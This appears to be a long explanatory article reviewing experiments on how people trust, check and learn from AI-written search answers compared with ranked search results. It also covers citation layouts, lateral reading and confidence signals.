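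Readers moved the mouse over a citation number in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. The share of answers for which they opened a source must have been lower. However, 42% of the readers who saw citations moved the mouse over one at least once. That share was 58% with five citations and 25% with one.

People who checked an answer also trusted it less. Ding and colleagues interpret this as doubt leading to checking, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. The study can't rule out the reverse, that checking leads to doubt. Seeing a random citation had little lasting effect on trust, since people who had looked at one rated the next few answers about as highly as before.

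### Where the two experiments agree and differ

Both experiments found that citations raise trust, that readers seldom check them, and that bad citations have much or all of the effect of good ones. Their results differ on whether bad citations do any harm.

| | Li and Aral | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Nine set by the researchers | Ten of the participant's own |
| Effect of citations on trust | +0.09 on a 7-point scale | +0.37 (one) or +0.44 (five) on a 10-point scale |
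| What "bad" means | One broken or irrelevant link in the answer | Every citation taken from another question |
| How a reader could notice | Usually by clicking | By moving the mouse over the number |
| Bad citations compared with valid ones | −0.02, not significant | −0.27, significant |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how easy the bad citations were to notice. A reader can tell without clicking that a web address about dog food doesn't support an answer about the Moon. But readers looked at too few of the addresses for this to explain a gap of 0.27 points. If they checked only one answer in ten, trust in those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points to produce that gap, but checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, less than one point below answers with valid citations.

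Chance may explain part of the remaining difference between the two studies' main results. Ding and colleagues treated each person's ten ratings as independent. Li and Aral used a stricter test to avoid this problem, and it roughly doubled the uncertainty of their estimates. If the uncertainty of Ding and colleagues' estimates also doubled, the benefit of having citations would still be just statistically significant, but the harm from random citations would not.

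Both teams collected their data before Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. AI-written search answers were still new to many of the people they studied, and about a third of Li and Aral's participants had never used a generative search engine.

### What expert users find hard to judge

These experiments measured trust but didn't ask people to explain it. In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) asked 21 people to think aloud as they compared Google with a generative system (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat). Nearly all had a doctorate or were working towards one. They first asked technical questions from their own fields, where they could often tell when an answer was wrong, and then asked questions on debated topics.

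| Complaint about the generative systems | Participants (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Citations that do not support the sentence or misread the source | 21 |
| Too little detail | 21 |
| Only one side of a debated question | 19 |
| Selective use of what a source contains | 19 |
| Claims without a citation | 18 |
| Wording that is too confident | 16 |
| No indication of why the system chose these sources | 15 |
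| Extra work to check the answer | 14 |
| Sources listed but not used | 13 |
| Several citations with the same content | 12 |

The researchers were looking for shortcomings and didn't compile a matching list for Google, so the table can't show that generative search is worse. It is more useful for showing what readers can't see from the answer alone. One participant recognised a statement as true but couldn't find it in the cited page. A reader without that expertise would have had to take the statement and the citation on trust. Another participant found that the first two sources had the same content in different formats, so one piece of evidence looked like two.

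Even these experts described taking citations at face value. One said, "You see a citation, you assume it's a valid source," and added that they don't verify it. Others said that if they had to open every source, they might as well have used Google.

Participants opened about one source per question with the generative systems and 3.8 with Google. The comparison somewhat favors Google, because the generative systems listed only about four sources per answer, and Google users often have to open a page to read more than a snippet. Both figures are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers had encouraged people to click. The Chrome experiment showed that people searching on their own open far fewer pages.

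Participants also opened fewer sources when they agreed with the premise of the question. A participant who thought zoos should exist might have to ask either why they should exist or why they shouldn't. Participants opened an average of 0.48 cited sources when the question matched their own view, compared with 1.72 when it went against it. In a separate test of 303 questions, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that the systems gave one-sided answers to between 50% and 80% of debate questions, usually agreeing with the question's premise. Someone whose question assumes their own view is therefore likely to get an answer that agrees with them, and is less likely to check its sources.

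### Have habits changed?

Newer studies, most of them small, suggest that people still rarely open citations. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) compared four ways of displaying sources in an experiment with 394 participants. Making sources more visible led people to hover over them much more often, but people rarely clicked on them in any version. Hovering, the measure that Ding and colleagues used, may therefore depend more on page layout than on whether people are checking the sources.

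In Ouyang and Narechania's *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), 12 students judged whether answers from nine chatbots were accurate. This gave them a reason to check the references, but they used few of them. ChatGPT's drew the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. Some students may not have needed to check because they already knew the answers to questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn.

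Citations matter more for some questions than for others. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers, first plain and then with an added explanation, and asked each time which they trusted. Naming the sources raised trust more than any other kind of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, people largely ignored it. Some participants skipped the explanations when they felt they knew the subject. This may help explain why Li and Aral found such small effects, since most of their questions were about politics, where many people have made up their minds.

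Readers who do check an answer may not be using independent sources. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, and participants felt no need to open them. When they did check a fact, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used, so they would have missed an error in those sources.

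## Do people reach more accurate conclusions with synthesised answers or with ranked results?

If people seldom open sources, their beliefs depend heavily on what they read first. Either format could then lead to more accurate conclusions, because a synthesised answer may be right more often than the top few links, but readers may also be less likely to notice when it is wrong. People can misunderstand a right answer or catch a wrong one, so researchers have to measure the accuracy of users' conclusions separately from the accuracy of the system's answers.

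### How well people judge ranked results

Ranked results give readers a choice of sources, which helps only those who choose well. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that people pay disproportionate attention to the top results, and that search engines tend to put already popular pages there. When the prominent results favour one side of an issue, people's opinions can move towards that side, often without their noticing. Researchers call this the search engine manipulation effect, and it is strongest in people who had no firm opinion to begin with.

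A slanted AI summary can also shift opinions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people viewed mock search results pages on four debated topics. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes closer to its position than those who saw none. The study compared pages with and without a summary, so it is unclear whether a slanted summary is more persuasive than a slanted ranking.

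Searching can make people less accurate. In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge news stories and encouraged some to search online first. Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* reports that 3,006 people rated recently published stories, and that those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false ones as true. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 people would otherwise believe a false story, about 36 would believe it when encouraged to search. Four repeats of the experiment gave consistent results.

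The effect appeared mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. One possible reason is that few reliable pages cover a new false story, so a search mostly turns up other sites repeating it. Searching also increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources, but Aslett and colleagues found less consistent evidence that it did so for true stories from mainstream sources.

### Which system is right more often?

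Relying on the top result is not always a mistake. In *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024) put 150 yes-or-no health questions to four search engines and seven language models, with no human users involved. They used software to extract an answer from each page the search engines returned. The search engines were right 50% to 70% of the time and the language models about 80%.

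Much of that gap came from pages that gave no clear yes or no. Among pages that did, 80% to 90% were right. The researchers also simulated a "lazy" searcher, who accepts the first clear answer, and a "diligent" one, who takes the majority view of three. The lazy searcher did as well as the diligent one or better, despite looking at about two results rather than about five.

The language models were generally more accurate than both simulated searchers, although their accuracy depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 68% on one of the three sets of questions, even with the prompt that worked best overall. When the researchers gave the models search results to read, the smaller ones improved by up to 30%.

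All these models are now out of date, but NPR's 2026 propaganda test also favoured chatbots, which failed about half as often as pages of search results. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) has a better design for testing current systems. It uses yes-or-no questions from real search logs and includes AI overviews. It also measures how often each system reaches a verdict separately from how often the verdict is right, which distinguishes pages that don't answer the question from pages that answer it wrongly.

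### What gets lost between the system and the person

People can fail to get the right answer from a system even when it is able to produce that answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models or to a control group that could use whatever method they normally would at home. Most of the control group used internet search or their own knowledge. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They then had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

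| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, so they left out about half of the correct suggestions they had received. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which means it named one in a little under half of its answers. The groups chose the right course of action about equally often, in about 43% of all answers, compared with 56.3% for the models alone.

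The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important details, and only seven of those participants added more later. Participants received an average of 2.2 suggested conditions per conversation, about a third of which were right, and were poor at choosing among them. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

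The control group could use any source, so the experiment doesn't compare language models with ranked results alone. The models were also older ones, and a chatbot that asked about missing symptoms might lose less information. But the results show that a model's own score is not a reliable guide to the accuracy its users will reach. Bean and colleagues found that a model's performance on medical exam questions didn't predict how well people would do with it, and neither did its performance in conversations with a second language model playing the patient.

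### Faster decisions and missed errors

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. They ran the experiments in spring 2023 and first posted the results that July as *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. In the first experiment, 90 Americans imagined running a delivery service. They chose between two sport utility vehicles five times, each time by working out which had more cargo space for its length. One group used a search engine that returned links, and the other used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose.

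| | AI tool | Ranked results |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Queries per task | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Correct on the first four tasks | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| Correct on the last task | 47% | 93% |
| Rating of the experience, from 1 to 5 | 4.41 | 3.10 |

The AI tool halved the time, and the small difference in accuracy on the first four tasks could be due to chance. For the last task, the researchers included a Toyota 4Runner because the model often gave its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. The 47% therefore shows how people cope with a likely error, but doesn't measure how often errors occur.

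Of the 51 people using the AI tool, 27 received a wrong answer and chose the wrong vehicle. None of them went back to check the answer. The other 24 had worded their questions differently or asked more questions, and the tool gave them the right figures. Afterwards, the two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally.

A second experiment, with 120 people and an older model, tested whether a visible warning would help. On the task where the model was likely to be wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without a warning, 53% when red highlighting marked numbers that the model had given a low probability, and 58% when green highlighting also marked high-probability numbers. The highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. However, the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first on that task, so asking again was much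 more likely to help than it would be with a system that repeats its mistakes.

### A wrong overview above the links

Participants in that study had either an answer or a list, but Google usually shows both. Bink and colleagues tested whether the links below an AI overview protect readers when the overview is wrong. Each participant searched for the answer to one medical question, such as whether traction helps with low back pain. Some saw only ten links, and others saw the links with an overview above them. The overview gave a false answer whenever someone tried to get a direct answer to the medical question.

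Of the people who saw only links, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those who also saw the overview. Both groups were equally confident, at about 5.3 out of 7. The overview also seems to have discouraged people from looking further, since 64% of those who saw it opened at least one result, compared with 85% of those who saw only links. Across the whole experiment, including a third group with a coaching chatbot, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% of the time for those who didn't, though this may be because more careful people opened more results.

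The links didn't guarantee a good answer either. Snippets that said only "yes" were about twice as common as those that said only "no", but they drew 96.9% of the first clicks on these two kinds. Across all groups, 89% of participants were right about melatonin for jet lag, where the correct answer was yes. On the other two questions, where the correct answer was no, 42% and 33% were right. With just three questions, other differences between the topics could explain part of this gap, but a preference for good news would harm readers of either format.

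*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) found the same pattern with questions about videos. An AI assistant made people much more accurate when they hadn't watched the relevant part. In the last round, without telling participants, the researchers replaced the assistant with one that gave wrong answers. Accuracy on questions about unwatched parts fell to about 20%, while people's confidence in their answers stayed roughly the same.

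### When the answers are mostly right

The studies with planted or likely errors show the risk of relying on an AI system, but not how well people do in ordinary use. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did not plant errors in the chatbots' answers. The team, led from the UK AI Security Institute, asked 1,147 people to research political topics such as immigration and climate change, using either an internet search engine or one of three chatbots. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements before and after their research.

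Chatbot users and search users both came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by nearly the same amount. The chatbot users spent about 18 minutes on their research and the search users about 20. In a further trial with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to flatter users' existing beliefs or to argue for one side, and neither instruction detectably changed what people learned. The topics were widely discussed, so a model probably has plenty of good training material on them. The chatbots mostly lacked web search, so current ones might do better on recent events.

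Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, reached a similar result in two nationally representative American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, but not substantially more than people who used Google.

### Do people learn less from a finished answer?

In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) report seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Those who learned from a language model's summary tended to develop shallower knowledge than those who used web search, even when the core facts in the results were the same. Melumad and Yun argue that people learn more deeply when they have to find and combine sources themselves.

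In one experiment, 1,501 people rated written advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that the raters found advice based on a language model less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web search, and were less willing to follow it. These ratings measure how useful the advice seemed, so they can't show that its writers held more false beliefs. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* adds that the writers' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. People with more at stake might ask a chatbot further questions or read around the subject.

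In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested whether help from AI leaves people better at judging claims by themselves. They gave 961 Americans claims to check. One group received an AI verdict with evidence, another explored evidence with an AI system that gave no verdict, a third searched on its own, and a fourth read unrelated news. About ten days later, the researchers tested everyone again on new claims, without the AI system.

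| Group | Correct straight after the task | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| AI guidance, no verdict | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

People who saw the AI verdicts answered correctly more often on the day than people who searched for themselves, but later they did no better than people who had read unrelated news. The AI verdict group's accuracy fell from 85% to 58% even on claims they had already checked.

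The result for people who searched on their own is less certain. The researchers added that group later, so they didn't randomly assign people between it and the others. Only 45.8% of the group returned for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. If those who dropped out had returned and averaged 48%, the whole group would have scored about 61%, no better than the people who read unrelated news. Participants could also search with any tool they liked, including a chatbot. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that seeing AI verdicts doesn't teach people to check claims themselves than that one session of searching does.

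In Churina and colleagues' study, searching helped people straight after the task, which seems to conflict with Aslett and colleagues' findings. The difference may come from the kinds of claims tested. Churina and colleagues took theirs from collections that fact-checkers had already examined, so people could often find a verdict by searching, while Aslett and colleagues used new stories that fact-checkers might not have reached yet.

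### When the balance tips

People can get worse at spotting a system's errors as it becomes more accurate, because they rarely find any and stop checking. The experiment with vehicles may be a small example of this, since the difficult task came after four on which the AI tool had mostly been right. But people who miss a larger share of the errors can still end up with fewer false beliefs if the system makes fewer errors.

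Suppose a reader asks 1,000 questions. With ranked results, the first answer the reader finds is wrong 20% of the time, and the reader notices 40% of those errors. With synthesised answers, the answer is wrong 8% of the time, but the reader notices only 10% of the errors.

| | Ranked results | Synthesised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 80 |
| Errors noticed | 80 | 8 |
| False beliefs left | 120 | 72 |

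If e is the share of answers that are wrong and d is the share of errors that the reader notices and corrects, then

share of false beliefs = e × (1 − d)

Synthesised answers leave people with fewer false beliefs here if their error rate is below 0.12 ÷ 0.9, or about 13%. Above that, ranked results do better, even though their error rate is 20%. The formula leaves out correct answers that people reject or overlook, which were the main problem in the study by Bean and colleagues.

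The tipping point moves with how well people search. In the vehicle experiment, searchers were right about 93% of the time, so the AI tool had little room to improve on them. If a share p of tasks resembles the difficult one, the two groups' accuracy is equal when

95.3 − 48.3p = 92.3 + 0.7p

which gives p ≈ 0.06. Ranked results would win once more than about 6% of tasks were of that kind. Even this figure is generous to the AI tool, because its three-point advantage on the easy tasks may have been due to chance.

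The medical questions that Bink and colleagues used leave far more room for improvement, since only 65.9% of people with links alone answered correctly. Accuracy was 43.2% with a wrong overview, and they didn't test a correct one. If a correct overview raised accuracy to 85%, people would do better with overviews than with links alone as long as fewer than about 46% of the overviews were wrong. People who search poorly can therefore benefit from a system that makes enough errors to lower accuracy among people who search well.

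An average error rate can also hide differences between kinds of question. In the 1,000-question example, suppose that synthesised answers are wrong 5% of the time on 900 common questions and 35% of the time on 100 unusual ones. The total is still 80 errors. If ranked results work equally well on both kinds, readers end up with about 41 false beliefs on the common questions using synthesised answers and 108 using ranked results. On the unusual questions, they end up with about 32 using synthesised answers and 12 using ranked results. A reader who always uses synthesised answers therefore has fewer false beliefs overall but more on the unusual questions, where checking would have helped.

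The seriousness of the errors matters too. The 72 false beliefs from synthesised answers would do more harm than the 120 from ranked results if each were more than about 1.7 times as harmful. This might happen if those from synthesised answers concerned drug doses and those from ranked results concerned film dates.

Readers could also use some of the time they save to check the answers. At the speeds measured in the vehicle experiment, someone who used the AI tool for every task and then repeated about half the tasks with ordinary search would take no longer than someone who only searched.

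## What helps a reader judge an answer?

What readers gain from checking an answer depends on which claims they check, where they look, and how the answer is laid out. The layout can make the evidence easy to find, but it can also make readers feel that they don't need it.

### Lateral reading

Many people judge an unfamiliar website by how professional it looks or how convincing its text sounds. Fact-checkers leave the site almost immediately and open new browser tabs to find out what others say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who watched fact-checkers at work, called this lateral reading. Fact-checkers also look through a page of search results before clicking any of them, a habit known as click restraint.

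Students can learn the method. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) report that students who took six one-hour lessons over three months of a compulsory high school government course became significantly better at judging the credibility of digital content.

Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 studies of ways to teach people to judge sources. On average, trained groups did better than comparison groups by 0.42 standard deviations (g = 0.42), which would put a typical trained person ahead of about 66% of the comparison group. Lateral reading had the largest effect, at 0.55 (about 71%), though its margin of error overlaps with those of the other methods.

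The true effects may be smaller. About half of the results were statistically significant, but in one check the researchers estimated that 16% of all results, published or not, would be. That suggests many nonsignificant results were never published. Fendt and colleagues consider this bias unlikely, and another of their tests lowered the average effect only to 0.36. The results also varied so much that a new study of lateral reading could find anything from a small harmful effect to a very large benefit. Across all the methods, training changed how people searched (0.51) more than how well they judged credibility (0.29).

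The benefits of short training may not last. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomised study of 2,666 German adults. One group learned lateral reading, and another learned to search for evidence about the claim itself. Both became slightly better at telling credible from doubtful material, although some of the effects could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, all groups, including the control group, had improved, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference between them.

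These studies tested how people judge websites and news. Kalamazoo College's *AI Toolkit* recommends lateral reading for AI answers too, and the Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* is a school lesson that applies it to a chatbot. Neither is evidence that the method works as well for AI answers.

### Checking an answer that names few sources

Lateral reading starts from a known source, and a synthesised answer may not provide one.

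| Step | A link beside every claim | A few links | No links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out who publishes the source | Yes | Only for the sites cited | No |
| Read the claim in its original context | Yes | Only if the reader can work out which page has it | No |
| Search for the claim elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Look through the results before choosing a page | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without links, the reader has to search for the claim and see who else makes it, as the second German group learned to do. The first two steps are then possible again, because the reader can look up the publisher of each page the search finds.

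Checking a chatbot's answer on Google may add very little if the reader stops at the AI Overview, which is another AI-written answer and may be based on the same pages. The reader still needs to scroll down to the results or open a source.

### Checking the Artemis II claim

Xu and colleagues collected AI Overviews, including one that described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon. A page cited in that overview contradicted the description, and a reader could have found the mistake in four steps.

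First, a reader can pick the claim that matters. A typical overview makes 12 claims, and most readers need only one or two. Someone who wants to watch the Artemis II launch needs the date, while someone comparing the mission with Apollo 8, which orbited the Moon in 1968, needs the flight path. A reader can also check each part of a sentence separately, because Artemis II did have a crew and only the part about the orbit was wrong.

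Next, the reader opens a cited page. The median overview cited eight pages, so the best one to start with is the one linked beside the sentence. If the sentence has no link, the reader may be able to tell from the titles which page describes the flight.

The third step is to find the passage. Searching the page for "orbit" is quick but can mislead. According to the cited page, the mission "will not land on the moon or even go into lunar orbit". A reader who noticed only "lunar orbit" would think the page confirmed the overview, but the full sentence contradicts it. The plan, described in the next sentence, was to loop around the Moon.

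The reader now has two texts that disagree, and the cited page could be wrong or out of date, so the last step is to consult an independent source. NASA runs the mission, so its description of the flight plan would settle the question. A second news article would be weaker evidence, because both journalists might have relied on the same agency report.

Most checks would not find a contradiction, since cited pages contradicted only 2.7% of the claims in the study. If a credible page confirms a low-stakes claim, the reader can reasonably stop after the third step.

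### When is a check worth the time?

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, timed people as they checked single facts against a science article for general readers. Correct judgments took an average of 46 seconds. At that speed, checking all 12 claims in a median overview would take about nine minutes, even if the reader already knew which page to open for each claim. An independent search takes longer. In the vehicle experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people using ranked results needed 3.4 minutes per task, so checking one claim through all four steps might take between one and four minutes.

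Suppose that a claim has a probability p of being wrong, that a check would reveal the error with probability d, and that the check takes t minutes. The check saves time on average if acting on the error would cost more than

t ÷ (p × d)

If a three-minute check reveals 80% of errors and a claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, checking is worthwhile when an error would be at least as bad as losing about two hours. If the chance of an error is 20%, as it might be for an unusual question, the threshold falls to about 19 minutes. An error in a film's release date rarely does enough harm to reach either threshold, but an error in a weedkiller dose could reach both. A wrong drug dose could do so much harm that the reader should check even when an error is very unlikely.

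People describe using a similar rule. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) was more likely to check an answer when it seemed illogical, when they couldn't judge it from their own knowledge, and when a mistake would have a large impact. Others checked only if an answer looked wrong.

It is risky to rely on noticing that an answer looks wrong. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or a blood-pressure drug. Some of the answers were wrong, including advice to water a snake plant every day. Participants rated the accuracy of the correct answers at 3.78 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the wrong ones at 3.63. They could not look anything up, so the small gap shows that most people can tell little about an answer's accuracy from its wording.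 The Artemis II claim would have been especially hard to recognize as wrong, because spacecraft often do orbit the Moon.

### Where the sources appear

Designers can make checking quicker. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (December 2025), He and Liu tested one way to do this. They asked 394 Americans to research a debated question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, then write a short essay. Everyone used a chatbot built on a Perplexity model and sent it at least four prompts. A control group saw no sources, and the others saw them in one of four layouts.

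| Layout | How source details appeared | Hovers per person | Clicks per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | After a click on a button | 3.8 | 0.85 (highest) |
| Hover card | When the mouse was over a citation | 5.2 | 0.32 (lowest) |
| Footer | Always visible below the answer | 26.7 | Between these |
| Sidebar | Always visible beside the matching text | 24.0 | Between these |

The two layouts that always showed sources got about five times as many hovers, but some may have been accidental, since it is easy to move the mouse across a large card. With hover cards, people clicked only about seven times per 100 prompts. The card included a snippet of the page, so they may have seen what they needed there, or they may have taken the card itself as sufficient proof.

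The layout also seemed to affect how much people thought they had learned. When answers had few citations, people who saw the footer or sidebar reported a smaller gain in knowledge than the control group, but this gap shrank as citations increased. At the published rates, it would disappear at around 25 citations. The researchers had people rate their own knowledge and did not test it, so a lower rating could mean that the sources had made some people more aware of what they didn't know.

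People who saw the sidebar also moved further towards agreement with the statement they were researching. A layout that makes evidence look easy to reach could therefore make an answer more persuasive even when few people read the evidence. This result is tentative because it appeared in only one of four layouts, barely passed the usual test of statistical significance, and was one of dozens of comparisons.

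### Google's link changes in 2026

Google has moved in the same direction. In February, according to Search Engine Roundtable, it began showing groups of links in a pop-up when desktop users hovered over them. On 6 May, Budaraju (2026) announced further changes to AI Overviews and AI Mode in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*. More links now appear beside the text they relate to, and on desktop computers a preview shows details such as the website's name or the page's title. Google also began labelling links from a user's news subscriptions, previewing comments from forums and social media, and suggesting further reading at the end of many answers.

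A link beside the text shortens the second step of the Artemis II check if the linked page supports the claim, but it might not. In Google's own example, an answer about cycling along the Californian coast could show a blog post with training suggestions beside the daily mileage. That post may be useful to a cyclist without confirming the mileage.

Google's evidence for the changes is thin. Robby Stein of Google said the February pop-ups were "more engaging" in the company's tests but gave no figures. Budaraju, a vice president at Google, writes that people may hesitate to click when they don't know where a link leads. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s AI Search Now Shows More Links* notes that Google did not say how many more links users would see, or provide the data publishers need to judge the effect on their traffic.

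He and Liu's experiment independently tested similar designs, though it came before the May changes and did not use Google. Hover cards produced the fewest clicks, which gives some reason to doubt that previews will increase them. But Google's previews show less of the page than those cards did, so more people may be curious enough to open it. Even without a click, a preview could help a reader notice that the source for a medical claim is a shop's website.

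### Quoted passages and automatic checkers

A layout can also show readers the evidence itself. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, who tended to prefer excerpts from a source to a bare link because an excerpt showed which part of the source the answer relied on.

Irons and colleagues tested this with 162 people, who judged 15 facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI system's answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the averages in the paper.

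| Evidence shown | Seconds per correct judgment | Judgments correct | Errors caught | Correct facts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | About 74% | About 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | About 81% | About 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | About 40% | About 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but they don't reflect a large difference in what people missed. Someone who accepted every fact would have been right 70% of the time. Readers of the AI explanations came much closer to doing that, and they missed more than half of the errors.

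With the paragraphs, people took over a quarter less time than with the full article and caught at least as many errors. But they also rejected more of the correct facts, probably because the supporting sentence was sometimes elsewhere in the article. Excerpts can also leave out a condition or cut a sentence in a misleading place. An excerpt from the Artemis II page that began at "go into lunar orbit" would seem to confirm the error. *HoT* (2025) found that highlighting the relevant facts helped people check AI answers faster, but it cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

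The test put automatic checkers at a disadvantage because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, even the wrong ones. They told participants, however, that a different AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct. A model asked to look for errors might have done better. Still, the result shows that people will follow a confident explanation when they have nothing else to compare it with.

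Even a good checker raises false alarms. Suppose 30 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a checker flags 80% of the wrong claims and 5% of the right ones. It would flag 24 wrong claims and about 48 right ones, so two-thirds of its warnings would be mistaken and readers might learn to ignore them. Still, only about 0.6% of the unflagged claims would be wrong, compared with 3% of all the claims. Human checks like those by Xu and colleagues can show how often such software is wrong, but comparing claims with the cited pages cannot catch mistakes in those pages.

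The benefit may not last either. Churina and colleagues cite an experiment by Rani and others in which a persuasive conversation with an AI system immediately made people better at judging news, but four weeks later their ability to do so without help had declined significantly.

### Showing disagreement and confidence

A system could note where its sources disagree with each other or with the answer. In Xu and colleagues' data, such conflicts affected about 4% of claims, or roughly one claim for every two overviews, so there would be few enough notes to read. For Artemis II, the note might have been "One source describes a loop around the Moon without entering orbit", and the reader would have known what to check.

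A vague warning is less useful than a specific one. Some of the medical answers that Warren and colleagues showed people included the sentence "not all the sources I checked agree on this information", without naming the sources or explaining the disagreement. Across all topics and designs, answers with a low-confidence signal scored 3.62 for accuracy and those with a high-confidence signal scored 3.77. The effect of the sentence about sources was not detectably different from that of a label or a percentage. A more specific note could still fail if the system overlooks the conflict or presents one unreliable page as a serious challenge to nine good ones.

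People also disagree about what confidence markings mean. The interviewees interpreted a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was right, or how closely it followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Confidence signals can lower trust, and in the vehicle experiment they helped people catch a likely error, but they could have the opposite effect on readers who think the answer has already been checked.

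Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how confidence information affects people's checking of AI answers. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search Google before deciding whether to accept it. A control group saw no confidence information. The other groups saw it for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for individual words.

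None of the three designs made people more accurate. The groups were right between 62% and 66% of the time, and the differences could be due to chance. But people who saw a score for each step of the reasoning opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched on 25%, compared with 34%. People who saw individual words marked agreed with the AI more often (73% compared with 67%).

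The model that wrote the answers also produced the scores, and such models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The three designs also looked quite different, so the level of detail may not explain all of the results. The scores for each step appeared in a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, which may have made participants feel that the answer had already been checked. One participant in that group saw no need to verify anything because the AI tool had already summarised the key information.
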